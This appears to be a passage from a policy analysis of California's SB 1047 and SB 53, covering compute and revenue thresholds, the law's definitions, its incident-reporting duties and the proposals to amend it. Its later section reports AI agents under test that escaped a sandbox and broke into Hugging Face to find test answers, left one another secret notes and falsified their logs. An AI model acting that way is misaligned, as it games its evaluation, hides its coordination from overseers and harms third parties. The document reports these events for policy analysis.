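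The bill's history supports Mowshowitz, because Wiener removed its similar-performance clause after complaints from people who built or invested in AI. The same dispute arose again in 2026 over a federal bill that Anthropic drafted with a threshold of 10^25. David Sacks, an investor who had advised President Trump on AI, wrote that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). At the end of November he warned that the lower threshold could impose costs on smaller developers and give better-funded laboratories an advantage.

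His complaint has some merit, because many startups could raise the roughly $10 million that 10^25 operations cost at 2024 prices. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts the proposed threshold about a hundred times below the 10^27 operations associated with leading models. But some leading models may use fewer than 10^26, which would put the threshold less than ten times below them.

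The prospect of more opposition explains why SB 1047 had a gap for small models, but it doesn't make the gap less dangerous. It shows only that lowering the threshold for general models was unpopular. None of the bill's four versions included a narrower extension, such as a duty to test tools that predict how viruses could escape immunity. That would have affected few startups, although university researchers might have objected.

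### Could a badly aimed law get in the way of a better one?

Critics can answer Cohen's proposal by arguing that the first law shapes later ones. Legislators who have passed an AI safety law may feel they have dealt with the subject, and later drafters tend to copy existing laws. Hooker adds the practical point that governments have few staff who understand AI, so officials who spend time on the largest models have less time for the models already in wide use.

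The 10^26 figure is decent evidence that thresholds become hard to change once adopted. Biden's order used it in 2023, SB 1047 copied it in 2024, and SB 53 kept it in 2025, even though Trump had by then revoked the order and Hooker had pointed out that nobody had justified the number.

How much hardening would it take to make the veto the better choice? In the earlier invented example, large models would cause 60 units of harm and small ones 40, and the bill would halve the harm from large models. If those figures are yearly and a later, wider law would halve the harm from both kinds, the bill would prevent 30 units a year and the wider law 50.

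Suppose also that without the bill, the wider law would arrive in two years. Until then the state would have no law and would lose 50 units of protection a year, or 100 in total. With the bill in force it would lose only 20 a year, so the bill would do as much harm as the veto only if it kept the wider law from arriving for five years. If large models caused only 20 units of harm and small ones 80, the state would lose 40 a year under the bill, and a wait of two and a half years would be enough.

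The critics' argument therefore holds only if small models cause most of the harm or a partial law delays a better one by years, and only if the better law is on its way. More than two years after the veto, California had no law that put safety duties on small models, so the assumption of two years is generous to Newsom. However, SB 53 may have reduced the pressure for a wider law.

### Could rules on use reach dangerous models of any size?

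Newsom preferred to regulate how AI is used, which avoids the problem of model size. A rule on how a bank makes loans or how a hospital chooses treatments applies whether the software took 10^22 or 10^26 operations to train. Midha wanted the law to target malicious uses, and the Chamber of Commerce asked for better enforcement against uses of AI that were already illegal. A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that with enough money for inference compute, a model can perform as though it were ten times bigger, and that developers can also specialise small models. The witness therefore thought rules tied to particular uses would be a better way to reduce the risks.

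The first of Mowshowitz's two objections was that such rules can't prevent catastrophes. People can quickly adapt a capable general model to almost any purpose, and a developer that publishes the weights loses control over how the model is used. Releasing a pathogen is already a crime, and a regulation on software use won't deter someone willing to commit mass murder.

His second objection was that rules on use would burden the small firms that SB 1047 spared. Anyone who deployed an AI system could face a growing list of requirements and prohibitions. Ball shared this fear, and pointed out that an earlier Newsom order already required would-be state contractors to document all their uses of generative AI.

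The journalist Timothy Lee defended rules on use by arguing that safety is not a property of a model, though he admitted that such rules could turn out to be more onerous. Mowshowitz replied that the ability to cause a catastrophe is a property of a model, because nobody can take a model back once it is public. Each is right about a different danger, since a rule for hospitals can protect medical records, but a model that can coach a novice through making a weapon is dangerous wherever it runs, and its developer is the last party able to check it before release.

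A small biological design tool falls between these cases, since its output is harmless until somebody makes the molecule. This allows a better rule on use than the ones Newsom described. Companies that make DNA to order can screen every request for dangerous sequences, whichever model designed them and whether or not its weights are public. The Microsoft experiments showed that this screening is imperfect, but a legal duty to screen, with regular tests of the software, would cover sequences designed by small and large models alike. It would not prevent cyberattacks, which need no physical supplier.

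## Why did SB 53 keep the 10^26 line and add a revenue test?

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's narrower successor to SB 1047. It kept the 10^26 line, dropped the $100 million cost condition and reserved its heavier duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million. When Newsom complained that SB 1047 lacked an analysis of where AI was heading, he commissioned a study, which came out between the two bills.

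### What the governor's experts said about thresholds

The three academics Newsom chose led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. The group published a draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 responses. In June Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) published the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which took no position on any bill. Their chapter on scope compares four kinds of threshold that a law could use to pick out the developers it covers:

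| Basis of the threshold | Example for AI | Example from another field | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Number of employees | Workplace-safety rules that exempt firms with up to 10 employees from some injury records | Misses small firms with powerful models |
| Cost | Training compute | Pollution permits for plants that emit more than 100 or 250 tons a year | Weak guide to risk, and goes out of date |
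| Model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | Limit on lead in children's products | Known only after training |
| Impact | Number of commercial users | EU duties for platforms with 45 million users | Known only after release |

Their main advice was to choose a threshold that fits the purpose of the law. A legislature that wants to spare startups could use headcount or revenue, while one that wants to prevent misuse could test for the abilities that could be misused. It should also consider how early a developer can know whether the law applies, how easy the quantity is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. On the last point, they cite a New York law that relied on companies to decide for themselves whether it covered them, which can lead to widespread non-compliance.

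Bommasani and colleagues advised against general thresholds based on the developer, because a small company, such as China's DeepSeek, can build an influential and risky model. Even Anthropic and OpenAI might count as small by headcount. A threshold based on the developer could also cover a huge company in another industry that was only experimenting with AI.

The group had a mixed view of compute. They accepted the familiar points, including that developers can estimate it before training and that a fixed number soon goes out of date. They added that the operators of computing facilities may be able to verify it, but that it is a poor guide to how widely people will use a model. They also noted that models that handle different kinds of data need very different amounts of compute. The group did not discuss biology models here, but this last point explains why one number cannot suit both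 a chatbot and a protein-design tool.

They concluded that compute thresholds, "if used at all", may work best as an easy first filter to identify developers who deserve closer scrutiny. The phrase "most attractive option", which Inside Global Tech quoted in its summary, compares compute only with other measures of cost, such as the size of the training data or the money spent, which are harder to compare between developers. That was a reason to drop SB 1047's $100 million condition, but not a general endorsement of compute.

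Responses to the draft explain some of this caution. Some respondents called compute thresholds useful and necessary, while others wanted the group to dismiss them more firmly, but all accepted that the thresholds had serious flaws. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) agreed with the draft that compute combined with other measures was better than a developer-level threshold, and asked for more emphasis on updating. The final version added that emphasis and sharpened the criticism of relying on compute alone.

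The group pointed to the EU's AI Act as an example of how to combine measures. A model trained with 10^25 operations falls under the Act's stricter rules by default, but the regulator can also consider other evidence, such as test results or the number of business users. A scientific panel can raise an alert about a risky model below that threshold. These extra criteria can therefore bring more models under the stricter rules.

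The report did not settle Newsom's claim about small, specialised models. It covers foundation models, meaning general-purpose models that many applications build on, because the group understood his request to be about those. For the same reason, its scope excluded proposals to regulate particular uses of AI, the approach Newsom had preferred in his veto message. Its warning about DeepSeek concerns small companies, not small models, although the two became confused in the debate over SB 53.

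### Why the July draft used 10^26

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, according to *California SB 53* in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The bill at first dealt with whistleblowers and with CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers and startups. The Senate passed it 37 to 0. On 9 July, three weeks after the working group reported, Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he had added transparency duties for developers. He promised that they would apply only to a few well-resourced companies and their most advanced models.

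The July text applied to any "large developer", which meant anyone who had trained at least one foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of revenue. A large developer would have had to publish a safety protocol, publish its risk assessments when it released a model, and report serious incidents to the Attorney General.

One of the bill's findings stated that a threshold of 10^26 operations captured the current frontier and covered only developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars on foundation models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, noted that the threshold was ten times the EU's and matched SB 1047's. Neither document cited evidence that danger began at 10^26. The threshold served to identify rich companies, but imperfectly, because at Jack Clark's 2024 prices a model trained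 with 10^26 operations could need as little as $70 million of compute.

The July text's most important feature for the small-models argument was that its duties extended to models below the 10^26 line. Once a company had trained one model above that line, its safety protocol had to address its other foundation models too. The company could leave a model out only if it published how it decided that the model posed no material risk of catastrophe. A large laboratory would therefore have had to account for a capable model trained with 8×10^25 operations.

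The drafters also admitted, in a finding in the July text, that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state might then need another law. If the Attorney General decided that such developers already posed a substantial risk, he had to send the legislature a proposal promptly, but he could not extend the duties to them himself. This was the closest that either bill came to directly answering Newsom's objection, and it amounted to a promise to look at the problem later.

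### Where the revenue test came from

The committee proposed the revenue test at the July hearing. Its staff quoted the working group's conclusion that compute worked best as a first filter, and presented the test as a response. To count as a large developer, a company would also need annual revenue above $100 million, a figure Anthropic had used a week earlier in its own proposal for transparency rules. The staff wrote that this would keep the burden off smaller startups, and Wiener agreed to the change. The same amendments deleted the finding that explained why the bill used 10^26.

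The revenue test suits the aim of protecting startups, and the working group had named revenue as a suitable measure for that purpose. But it does not answer the group's criticism, quoted by the staff, that compute tracks risk poorly, because revenue does not track risk any better. The law also covers only developers that meet both conditions, so adding the revenue test can only exempt developers. To catch a dangerous model that the compute line misses, a legislature needs an alternative condition, like the EU's, that can cover a model even when it does not meet the first.

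Using both tests avoids one of the faults the group saw in developer-level thresholds. A car maker with high revenue and a small AI project is outside the law because it has not trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The other fault remains, because a firm with low revenue and a powerful model avoids the heavier duties.

In a July letter that the committee reprinted, the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies quoted Newsom's veto message to argue against SB 53. They said the bill should consider a model's risk rather than its developer's size, because small models could present "much greater risks" than large ones. They suggested that it could instead anticipate national or international benchmarks of what models can do. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, complained that a $100 million compute-cost test could miss small but dangerous models, although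 that test was in SB 1047, not SB 53.

The Chamber of Commerce coalition cited DeepSeek, as the working group had, but DeepSeek is a poor example against the revenue test. At Clark's prices, the $6 million budget usually quoted for DeepSeek-V3 would have bought between 5×10^24 and 9×10^24 operations. Even if the true total was several times higher, because the budget left out the model's teacher, DeepSeek-V3 would have fallen below the compute line whatever the company earned. The example therefore supports a lower compute line, or a test of abilities, more than it supports removing the revenue test.

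### The changes of September 2025

The bill changed again on 5 September, about a week before the final votes. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a second analysis for a hearing on 11 September, lists the changes and attributes them to a wish "to address opposition concerns". Four of them affected which models and developers the law would cover:

- The revenue test rose from $100 million to $500 million.
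- Developers above 10^26 but below the revenue test, whom the July amendments had left out, gained a short list of basic duties.
- Foundation models below 10^26 dropped out of the bill, whoever made them.
- The Attorney General lost the power to redefine which developers were covered, and the state's Department of Technology gained a duty to make recommendations.

The committee did not name anyone who had asked for a $500 million revenue threshold, which was five times Anthropic's figure. The industry letters it printed did not request that figure and argued against exempting small companies, yet the amendment exempted more companies from the main duties. Presumably other companies or their lobbyists had asked for relief.

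The third change probably came from the Chamber of Commerce coalition, which had complained in July that the bill never defined a "frontier" model and treated all foundation models alike. The September text defined the term and limited the duties to models above 10^26. The coalition had earlier warned that small models could be dangerous, but the amendment it seems to have prompted exempted a large laboratory's smaller models. The coalition had also objected to giving the Attorney General "unfettered" power over the bill's scope, and the September text removed that power.

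In September the coalition wrote that the bill still did not address the risks from "small but malicious models", and it continued to oppose the bill unless the legislature amended it further. Anthropic supported the bill, partly because it spared smaller companies that were "less likely to develop powerful models". On 13 September the Senate approved the Assembly's changes by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*.

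### What the law defines

The law's main part is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It builds its scope from several definitions, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's guide, sets out:

- A **foundation model** is an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks.
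- A **frontier model** is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations.
- A **frontier developer** is a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model.
- A **large frontier developer** is a frontier developer with annual gross revenue above $500 million. The test uses the previous calendar year and includes the revenue of affiliated companies.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 for leaving out specialised models, but SB 53, which he signed, covers fewer of them. SB 1047 applied to any AI model above its thresholds, while SB 53 applies only to foundation models, which it defines as general. A protein-design model would therefore fall outside SB 53 even if its developer trained it with 10^27 operations. A costly model for a single field, such as OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind for biology, might lead to a dispute about whether its output is general enough.

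SB 53 is clearer than SB 1047 about later training. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the 10^26 total includes compute from later fine-tuning and other modifications, so a developer can't stay below the line by dividing the work into stages. The July amendments had also named reinforcement learning. The bill's wording did not mention the compute used to train a teacher model or generate synthetic data, so a model distilled from a larger one could still count as small under the law.

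The rule is weaker at covering companies that modify someone else's model. Suppose a firm takes an open-weight model trained with 8×10^25 operations and fine-tunes it with another 3×10^25. The total is 1.1×10^26, so the result is a frontier model. But the definition of a frontier developer also refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and this firm has used far less than 10^26. On a literal reading, the firm has made a frontier model without becoming a frontier developer, so it has no duties. A court could instead read the definition as including the computing power used to train the original model.

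SB 1047 was stricter with some firms that modify existing models. A firm that used 5×10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model would have taken on every duty in the bill, but it has none under a literal reading of SB 53.

### Which duties fall on which developers

All frontier developers must publish a short transparency report when they release a new frontier model. The report lists the release date, supported languages and types of output, intended uses, any restrictions, the developer's website and a way to contact the developer. Developers must also follow the law's whistleblower protections and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

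They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
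- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury;
- a frontier model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Large frontier developers must also publish, follow and annually review a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Their transparency reports must summarise their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. The developers must also regularly send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their own models internally, and give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns.

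The civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large frontier developers. The law requires reports from smaller frontier developers but sets no fine for failing to produce them. It also does not ban the release of a dangerous model. Latham & Watkins' guide *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* contrasts this with SB 1047 and notes that SB 53 does not make developers liable for what others do with their models.

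### Who can change the definitions?

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must advise whether and how to change the definitions of a frontier model and of the two tiers of developer. It must consider federal and international standards and consult academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. Its report goes to the legislature, which alone can change the definitions.

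Under SB 53, the Department of Technology can only propose changes to the compute line and the revenue test. According to the committee's September analysis, it may also propose criteria based on what a model can do. SB 1047 would have let its agency change the number of operations on its own, but not the $100 million condition.

The list of things to review does not include the definition of a foundation model. The department could recommend a broader definition of "frontier model" that includes specialised tools, but the law does not ask it to consider such tools. The committee's September summary also includes no successor to the Attorney General's duty to propose a remedy if smaller developers became dangerous.

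### Four models under both bills

Four hypothetical models serve as examples: a general model trained with 2×10^26 operations by a company with more than $500 million in revenue, the same model from a company with $50 million in revenue, a model the first company trained with 8×10^25 operations, and a biology model trained with 2×10^24 operations.

| Model | SB 1047 | SB 53 after the July hearing | SB 53 as enacted |
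|---|---|---|---|
| 2×10^26, rich company | All duties | All duties | All duties |
| 2×10^26, firm with $50 million revenue | All duties | None | Basic duties |
| 8×10^25, rich company | None | In the safety protocol, unless the company explains its exclusion | None |
| Biology model, 2×10^24 | None | None | None |

The revenue test greatly reduces the requirements for the second model. SB 1047 would have covered the firm fully, with a maximum first penalty of $14 million to $22 million for a model of this size, or 28 to 44 per cent of the firm's annual revenue. Under SB 53, the firm files a short report when it releases the model and reports any critical incidents.

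Few startups need this relief, however, because SB 53 applies only to firms that pay for more than 10^26 operations. A firm that spends at least $140 million on computing while earning $50 million must have rich investors, and could probably afford to write a safety framework. Revenue can understate the resources of a laboratory that has raised billions and sold little. The test will protect more ordinary startups as computing becomes cheaper. If a dollar buys about 30% more compute each year, 10^26 operations will cost roughly $25 million to $39 million by mid-2028.

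The third model shows what the September amendments removed. Its developer is a large frontier developer because of its other work, but SB 53 does not require a framework, a transparency report or incident reports for this model. The law only encourages developers to report incidents that involve smaller foundation models. Whistleblower protection is also narrower than it would have been under SB 1047, which would have protected an engineer who reported a critical danger from a model below its thresholds. SB 53's new protections cover dangers that result from a "catastrophic risk", which by definition comes from a frontier model, so an engineer worried about the 8×10^25 model would have to rely on older employment law.

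SB 53 is broader than SB 1047 in one respect, because it sets no minimum training cost. At the lower of Clark's prices, a rich company's model trained with 1.2×10^26 operations would have cost $84 million, too little for SB 1047 to cover it. SB 53 covers it, and will still cover such models as computing becomes cheaper.

Neither bill covers the biology model. The revenue test could not change that, because it only determines how much the law requires of developers already above 10^26. SB 53 eases the burden Newsom complained about by requiring much less and placing most of the requirements on high-revenue companies, but its coverage of small models is the same as SB 1047's or narrower.

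### Does a disclosure law need good aim?

A defender of SB 53 can reply that a poorly aimed threshold matters less when a law mainly requires disclosure. SB 1047 would have made the developer of a harmless large model pay for annual audits, while SB 53 makes it publish documents it has probably already written. Bommasani and colleagues observed that companies produce much of this information for their own use, and Anthropic told the committee that the bill would formalise what it and several competitors already did. Anthropic had an interest in rules it already met, but its description of industry practice was accurate enough.

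Disclosure still has some drawbacks. The Chamber of Commerce coalition compared publishing detailed reports on a developer's security to a bank posting the location of its cameras online. The final text lets companies redact sensitive details and keeps the summaries about internal use confidential, which answers most of that concern.

On harmless large models the reply is persuasive, because a disclosure law should cost very little in lost innovation.

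It works less well against the claim about false security, because a lighter law also prevents less harm. In the first invented example, SB 1047 prevented 30 units of harm, and complacency had to raise the harm from small models by 75 per cent to cancel that benefit. If SB 53 prevents only 6 units, a rise of 15 per cent is enough. SB 53 is therefore less vulnerable to this objection only if it also reassures people much less than SB 1047 would have. It might, since a company's own published assessment is a weaker promise than an audit. But the working group warned that the public might take such assessments as assurances of safety.

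The reply also undermines the case for a high threshold. If being covered by mistake costs a developer little, the legislature could have covered many more models. It could have kept the July rule for a large company's smaller models, or used the EU's line of 10^25. It could also have asked the makers of the few most worrying biological tools for a short report. The state would learn little about such a tool from SB 53's basic report, because the supported languages and release date don't show whether it could help a virus evade immunity. A useful report would have to include some assessment of misuse, which would cost more, though far less than SB 1047's audits.

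Disclosure is also supposed to produce evidence for better laws later. Bommasani and colleagues recommended starting with a narrow definition of reportable incidents and widening it as regulators learn. SB 53 follows that advice for frontier models, and both developers and members of the public can report incidents. But its definition of a critical safety incident covers only frontier models and the catastrophic risks that come from them. If a model trained with 8×10^25 operations helps someone attack a power grid, or a small biology tool helps someone design a pathogen, the law does not require anyone to tell the state. Officials will therefore need other evidence to judge whether Newsom was right about small models.

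## What has the 10^26 line missed since SB 53 took effect?

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. That July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into another company's systems, and California officials concluded that the law did not require a report. People who want to change SB 53 often cite the case, but they disagree about which part of the law explains why no report was required. If the 10^26 line was the reason, the case supports Newsom's complaint about laws that apply only to the largest models. Otherwise, it supports a different change to the law.

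### The Hugging Face incident

*How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, a report by San Francisco's public broadcaster KQED, describes an internal test of how well OpenAI's models could hack with the usual safety filters off. The models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, escaped the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models and data sets. They had reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own models.

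In late August the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 1,200 AI agents had found a message board where they left one another secret notes, and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents had also faked parts of their activity logs.

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives SB 53's incident reports, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their systems had entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover those cases either.

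### Which provision left it out?

KQED blames the definition of a critical safety incident, which it says covers only events that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. It adds that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

Three of the law's four kinds of incident require actual harm, and the hack caused no known death or injury and no known damage near $1 billion. The fourth, deception that defeats a developer's controls, does not require actual harm.

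The exclusion for evaluations belongs only to this clause, and it is narrower than KQED's summary suggests. OpenAI designed its test to provoke hacking but did not ask the agents to leave the test environment or falsify their logs, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion does not apply. Officials would then have had to decide whether the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, as the clause requires, and reasonable people could differ about that. Snow's words do not identify which condition he thought the hack failed to meet. The state's reading of the definition is defensible, but the text did not require it.

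Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave a different explanation on 4 December, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. He said that relying on the 10^26 line alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules.

This explanation is possible in principle, because all four kinds of incident concern frontier models, and a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations doesn't count as a frontier model. But McCandlish had little way of knowing whether it was true, since leading laboratories usually keep their training compute secret, and he acknowledged that Anthropic cannot see other developers' figures. He also had a reason to favour it, because Anthropic competes with OpenAI and had been asking for a lower line since June.

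Most of the other evidence points to the incident definition. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported outside estimates that recent OpenAI models were among the few above 10^26, so a later and stronger one probably was too. When Mission Local asked about the hack, the Office of Emergency Services replied that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", which concerns the type of event, not the size of the model. OpenAI, which knows how much compute it used, responded by asking for changes to what the law requires of frontier models. Those changes would not have applied to its own models if they were below the line.

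Some of the disagreement may arise because people use "threshold" both for the compute line and for how serious an incident must be to trigger a report. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies met SB 53's "thresholds" when it passed. Mission Local took her to mean the level of threat that triggers a report. If she meant compute, her remark conflicts with the estimates that Carnegie cited.

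Lowering the threshold could not have produced a report by itself, whatever the models' training compute. The hack caused no deaths or injuries and less than a billion dollars of damage, so even with a threshold of 10^25, officials would have had to decide whether the agents' deception qualified.

### What did California's own review recommend?

On 18 September, in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Newsom told the Government Operations Agency to consult national experts and send him recommendations by 16 November. Among other things, he asked it to consider updating the definition of a critical safety incident to include a range of loss-of-control events, "covering recently reported incidents from large frontier developers". Newsom therefore treated the definition as the problem and assumed that the companies concerned already exceeded the compute and revenue thresholds.

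The order also asked about auditors and a "kill switch", and LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes it as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. The preamble mentions apparent attempts by individuals to use AI products to make biological weapons, but none of the order's items concerns biological design tools.

The agency's report came out on 18 November. Its outside advisers were Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office; and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who had advised the U.S. AI Safety Institute. The agency also consulted the Office of Emergency Services. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026),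 which announced the report, lists these main recommendations:

- The state should set baseline standards that "all AI companies" must follow.
- Companies should undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment.
- Companies should have to report more kinds of safety incident and develop verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state should be able to order a shutdown in an emergency.
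- The state should be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

Wider incident reporting would address the Hugging Face case directly. Independent testing during training might have caught it earlier, because the models escaped before OpenAI released the more capable of them.

The phrase "all AI companies" is the only part of the announcement that might extend to small specialised models. Read literally, it includes a five-person firm with a protein-design tool. But the announcement refers to oversight for "powerful AI models", and it justifies the recommendations by citing models that escaped from tests and the prospect of self-improving AI, which are dangers of advanced general models. A legislature that wanted the baseline standards to cover biology tools would have to say so and write standards suited to them, since a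 shutdown plan is of little use for a tool that anyone can download.

SB 53 leaves the question of moving the 10^26 line to a separate process, the Department of Technology's yearly advice on definitions.

Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) draws on the governor's office and, as expected, collects praise for the report from safety advocates. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the report "tightly focused on the most important things". AVERI, a non-profit that works on outside audits of AI companies, urged Newsom to call a special session of the legislature or use his existing powers. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January.

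*With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that Newsom plans an order that would let agencies put new AI regulations into effect faster. Agencies can prepare under such an order, but only the legislature can change which models SB 53 covers or which incidents companies must report.

### What would OpenAI's proposal catch?

OpenAI published its own request on 21 August, a month before Newsom's order. Constantin reports that it asked for SB 53 to cover frontier models while developers are still training or evaluating them, and to require monitoring of those models for potential serious incidents. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development and proposed defining serious incidents as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

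That definition fits the Hugging Face hack closely, but it fits the other known cases less well. KQED describes another unreleased OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. Posting there doesn't necessarily expose confidential information, so OpenAI's definition might not cover the case. It may also not cover agents that hijack a website without taking data. California's order asked about a "range of loss-of-control incidents", which could include an escape that harms nobody outside the company. That wording is better for the state, because officials would learn of failed containment before a third party is harmed.

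OpenAI has mixed interests in asking for more regulation. It lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, and after the hack it needed to reassure regulators and investors. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, also reports an expert's view that the request could hinder competitors. OpenAI said its new safeguards had required "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Once it has paid for them, a law that makes its rivals pay for similar ones costs it little. This is a reason to examine the proposal's details, although a monitoring duty may be worth having whoever benefits.

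A later paper, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, urges governments to look beyond frontier developers and require companies that host and run AI models, companies that offer products based on them, and users to secure the systems they control. These duties need not depend on how many operations a model took to train. They would make it harder to steal or hijack a model, but would not require anyone to check whether a small biology tool could help design a pathogen.

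### What would the state learn from more reports?

A broader definition would produce more reports, but SB 53 requires little follow-up. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that state laws require developers to report safety incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI chose to admit outside investigators and set the limits of their work. Mission Local reports that they examined the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged noticing irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards or response had worked.

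*SB 53* exempts incident reports from California's public records law, so a report to the Office of Emergency Services would not by itself have told Californians about the hack. They know about it because Hugging Face and OpenAI published accounts. KQED notes that nobody in Sacramento or Washington can therefore say how many developers have had similar incidents and kept quiet.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that its lack of safeguards led to the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026). A lawsuit can recover money and force a company to hand over documents. But this one came four months after the disclosure, and the state could bring it only because the companies involved had made the hack public.

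### Should the line move to 10^25?

Anthropic described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53 in 2025, according to 凤凰网, and since June 2026 it has asked for a line of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish argued that 10^26 can miss capable models, and that policy should consider what models can do and how much AI speeds up research as well as the size of single training runs. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models fell below 10^26 is strong evidence for his first point.

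Anthropic's figure of 10^25 operations would roughly restore the level of ability that the legislature had in view in 2024. Suppose that some ability took 10^26 operations in September 2024, when Newsom vetoed SB 1047. By June 2026, the same ability would have taken about 1.5×10^25 operations if methods improved threefold a year, or about 4×10^24 if they improved sixfold. Anthropic's figure falls between the two. However, a fixed line would start to go out of date immediately. At the sixfold rate, a 10^25 line passed into law in 2027 would be about as outdated by 2029 as SB 53's line is now.

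So the power to adjust the line may matter more than the number itself. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), notes that California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can probably update its law, whereas Congress can take years to pass a law even when its members agree. It concludes that a federal law must let an agency change which models, developers and incidents it covers.

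Anthropic's interest is less clear than OpenAI's. McCandlish said that a lower line would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, because it believes its training is more efficient than its rivals', and that more Claude models would come under the rules. Anthropic thus appears to be asking for more regulation of itself. It already writes safety frameworks and risk reports, though, so extending the rules to more of its models would be less of a burden for it than starting from nothing would be for a newcomer.

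David Sacks makes that criticism. His October post warned that Anthropic's federal bill would "eventually" reach most of Silicon Valley, but allowed that some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St. He has an interest too, since investors in start-ups gain from lighter rules. Amodei answered an earlier version of the charge in August, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026). He wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier developers and help smaller competitors, and that many of the rules it had favoured exempted firms below a certain revenue or training budget, or applied only to cutting-edge models.

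Not all of these safeguards answer Sacks's objection. A rule for "cutting-edge" models still has to define the term, and if the definition is 10^25 operations, the same objection applies. As computing gets cheaper, a training run of that size may cost only $2.5 million to $4 million by mid-2028, which a modest start-up could afford. Sacks's word "eventually" is therefore fair for a rule that relies on a compute threshold alone.

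A revenue test is a much better answer. Under SB 53's test, a start-up with $50 million in revenue would avoid the heavier duties wherever the compute threshold was set. But if California only replaced 10^26 with 10^25 in its definition of a frontier model, the start-up would still bear the law's basic duties. Anthropic's version, which applies to large developers, would spare it those too.

Lowering the line would also make an ambiguity in SB 53 more important. The law does not clearly settle whether a firm that modifies someone else's open-weight model becomes a frontier developer. The question seldom matters now because few open-weight models are close to 10^26. Many more are near or above 10^25, so a legislature that lowered the line would need to answer the question first.

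### New York, Illinois and two outside assessments

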